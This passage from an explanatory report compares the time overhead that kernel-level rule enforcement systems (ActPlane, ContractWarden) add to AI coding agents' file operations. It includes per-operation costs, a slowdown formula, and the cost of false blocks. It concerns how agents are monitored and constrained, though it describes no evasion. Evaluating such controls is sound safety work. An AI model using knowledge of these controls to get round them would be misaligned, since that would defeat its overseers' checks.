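These results are compatible because each check adds a small, roughly fixed amount of time. If a program makes n operations, each check adds d seconds, and the program takes T seconds without checks, then

slowdown ≈ n × d / T

A file-access test does almost nothing except make system calls, so n is very large for the time it takes. An agent spends most of its time waiting for the model, so T is large and the same checks add only a small percentage. The percentages are also higher on the physical machine because the unprotected test runs faster there, so the added time makes up a larger share of the total.

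The two groups got fairly similar results for how much time ActPlane adds to file operations. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with a single rule, ActPlane added about 0.7 microseconds to opening a file and 0.5 to writing. Cui and colleagues' simplest test on the physical machine took about 1.1 seconds longer with ActPlane. If that test opened, read and closed a file a million times, as their other simple file tests did, ActPlane added about 1.1 microseconds each time.

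The lower figures better reflect ordinary agent work. Joos and Pradel counted about 28,000 operations that needed a verdict in an average coding task lasting about a minute. If all of them were file openings, with 100 ActPlane rules in force, the checks would add about 0.4 seconds, or 0.6 per cent. A task that compiles a large program or searches millions of files would slow down more.

ContractWarden can also slow down programs it doesn't control. When it was loaded, the file-access tests took 8 to 14 per cent longer for such a program, because the kernel has to run the hook before it can determine that no restriction applies.

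None of ActPlane's speed tests included a rule that fired. When a rule fires, the agent usually needs at least one more turn with the model, which Zheng and colleagues say takes 2 to 10 seconds. One false block that adds a two-second turn therefore takes as much time as checking more than 150,000 file openings with 100 rules in place.
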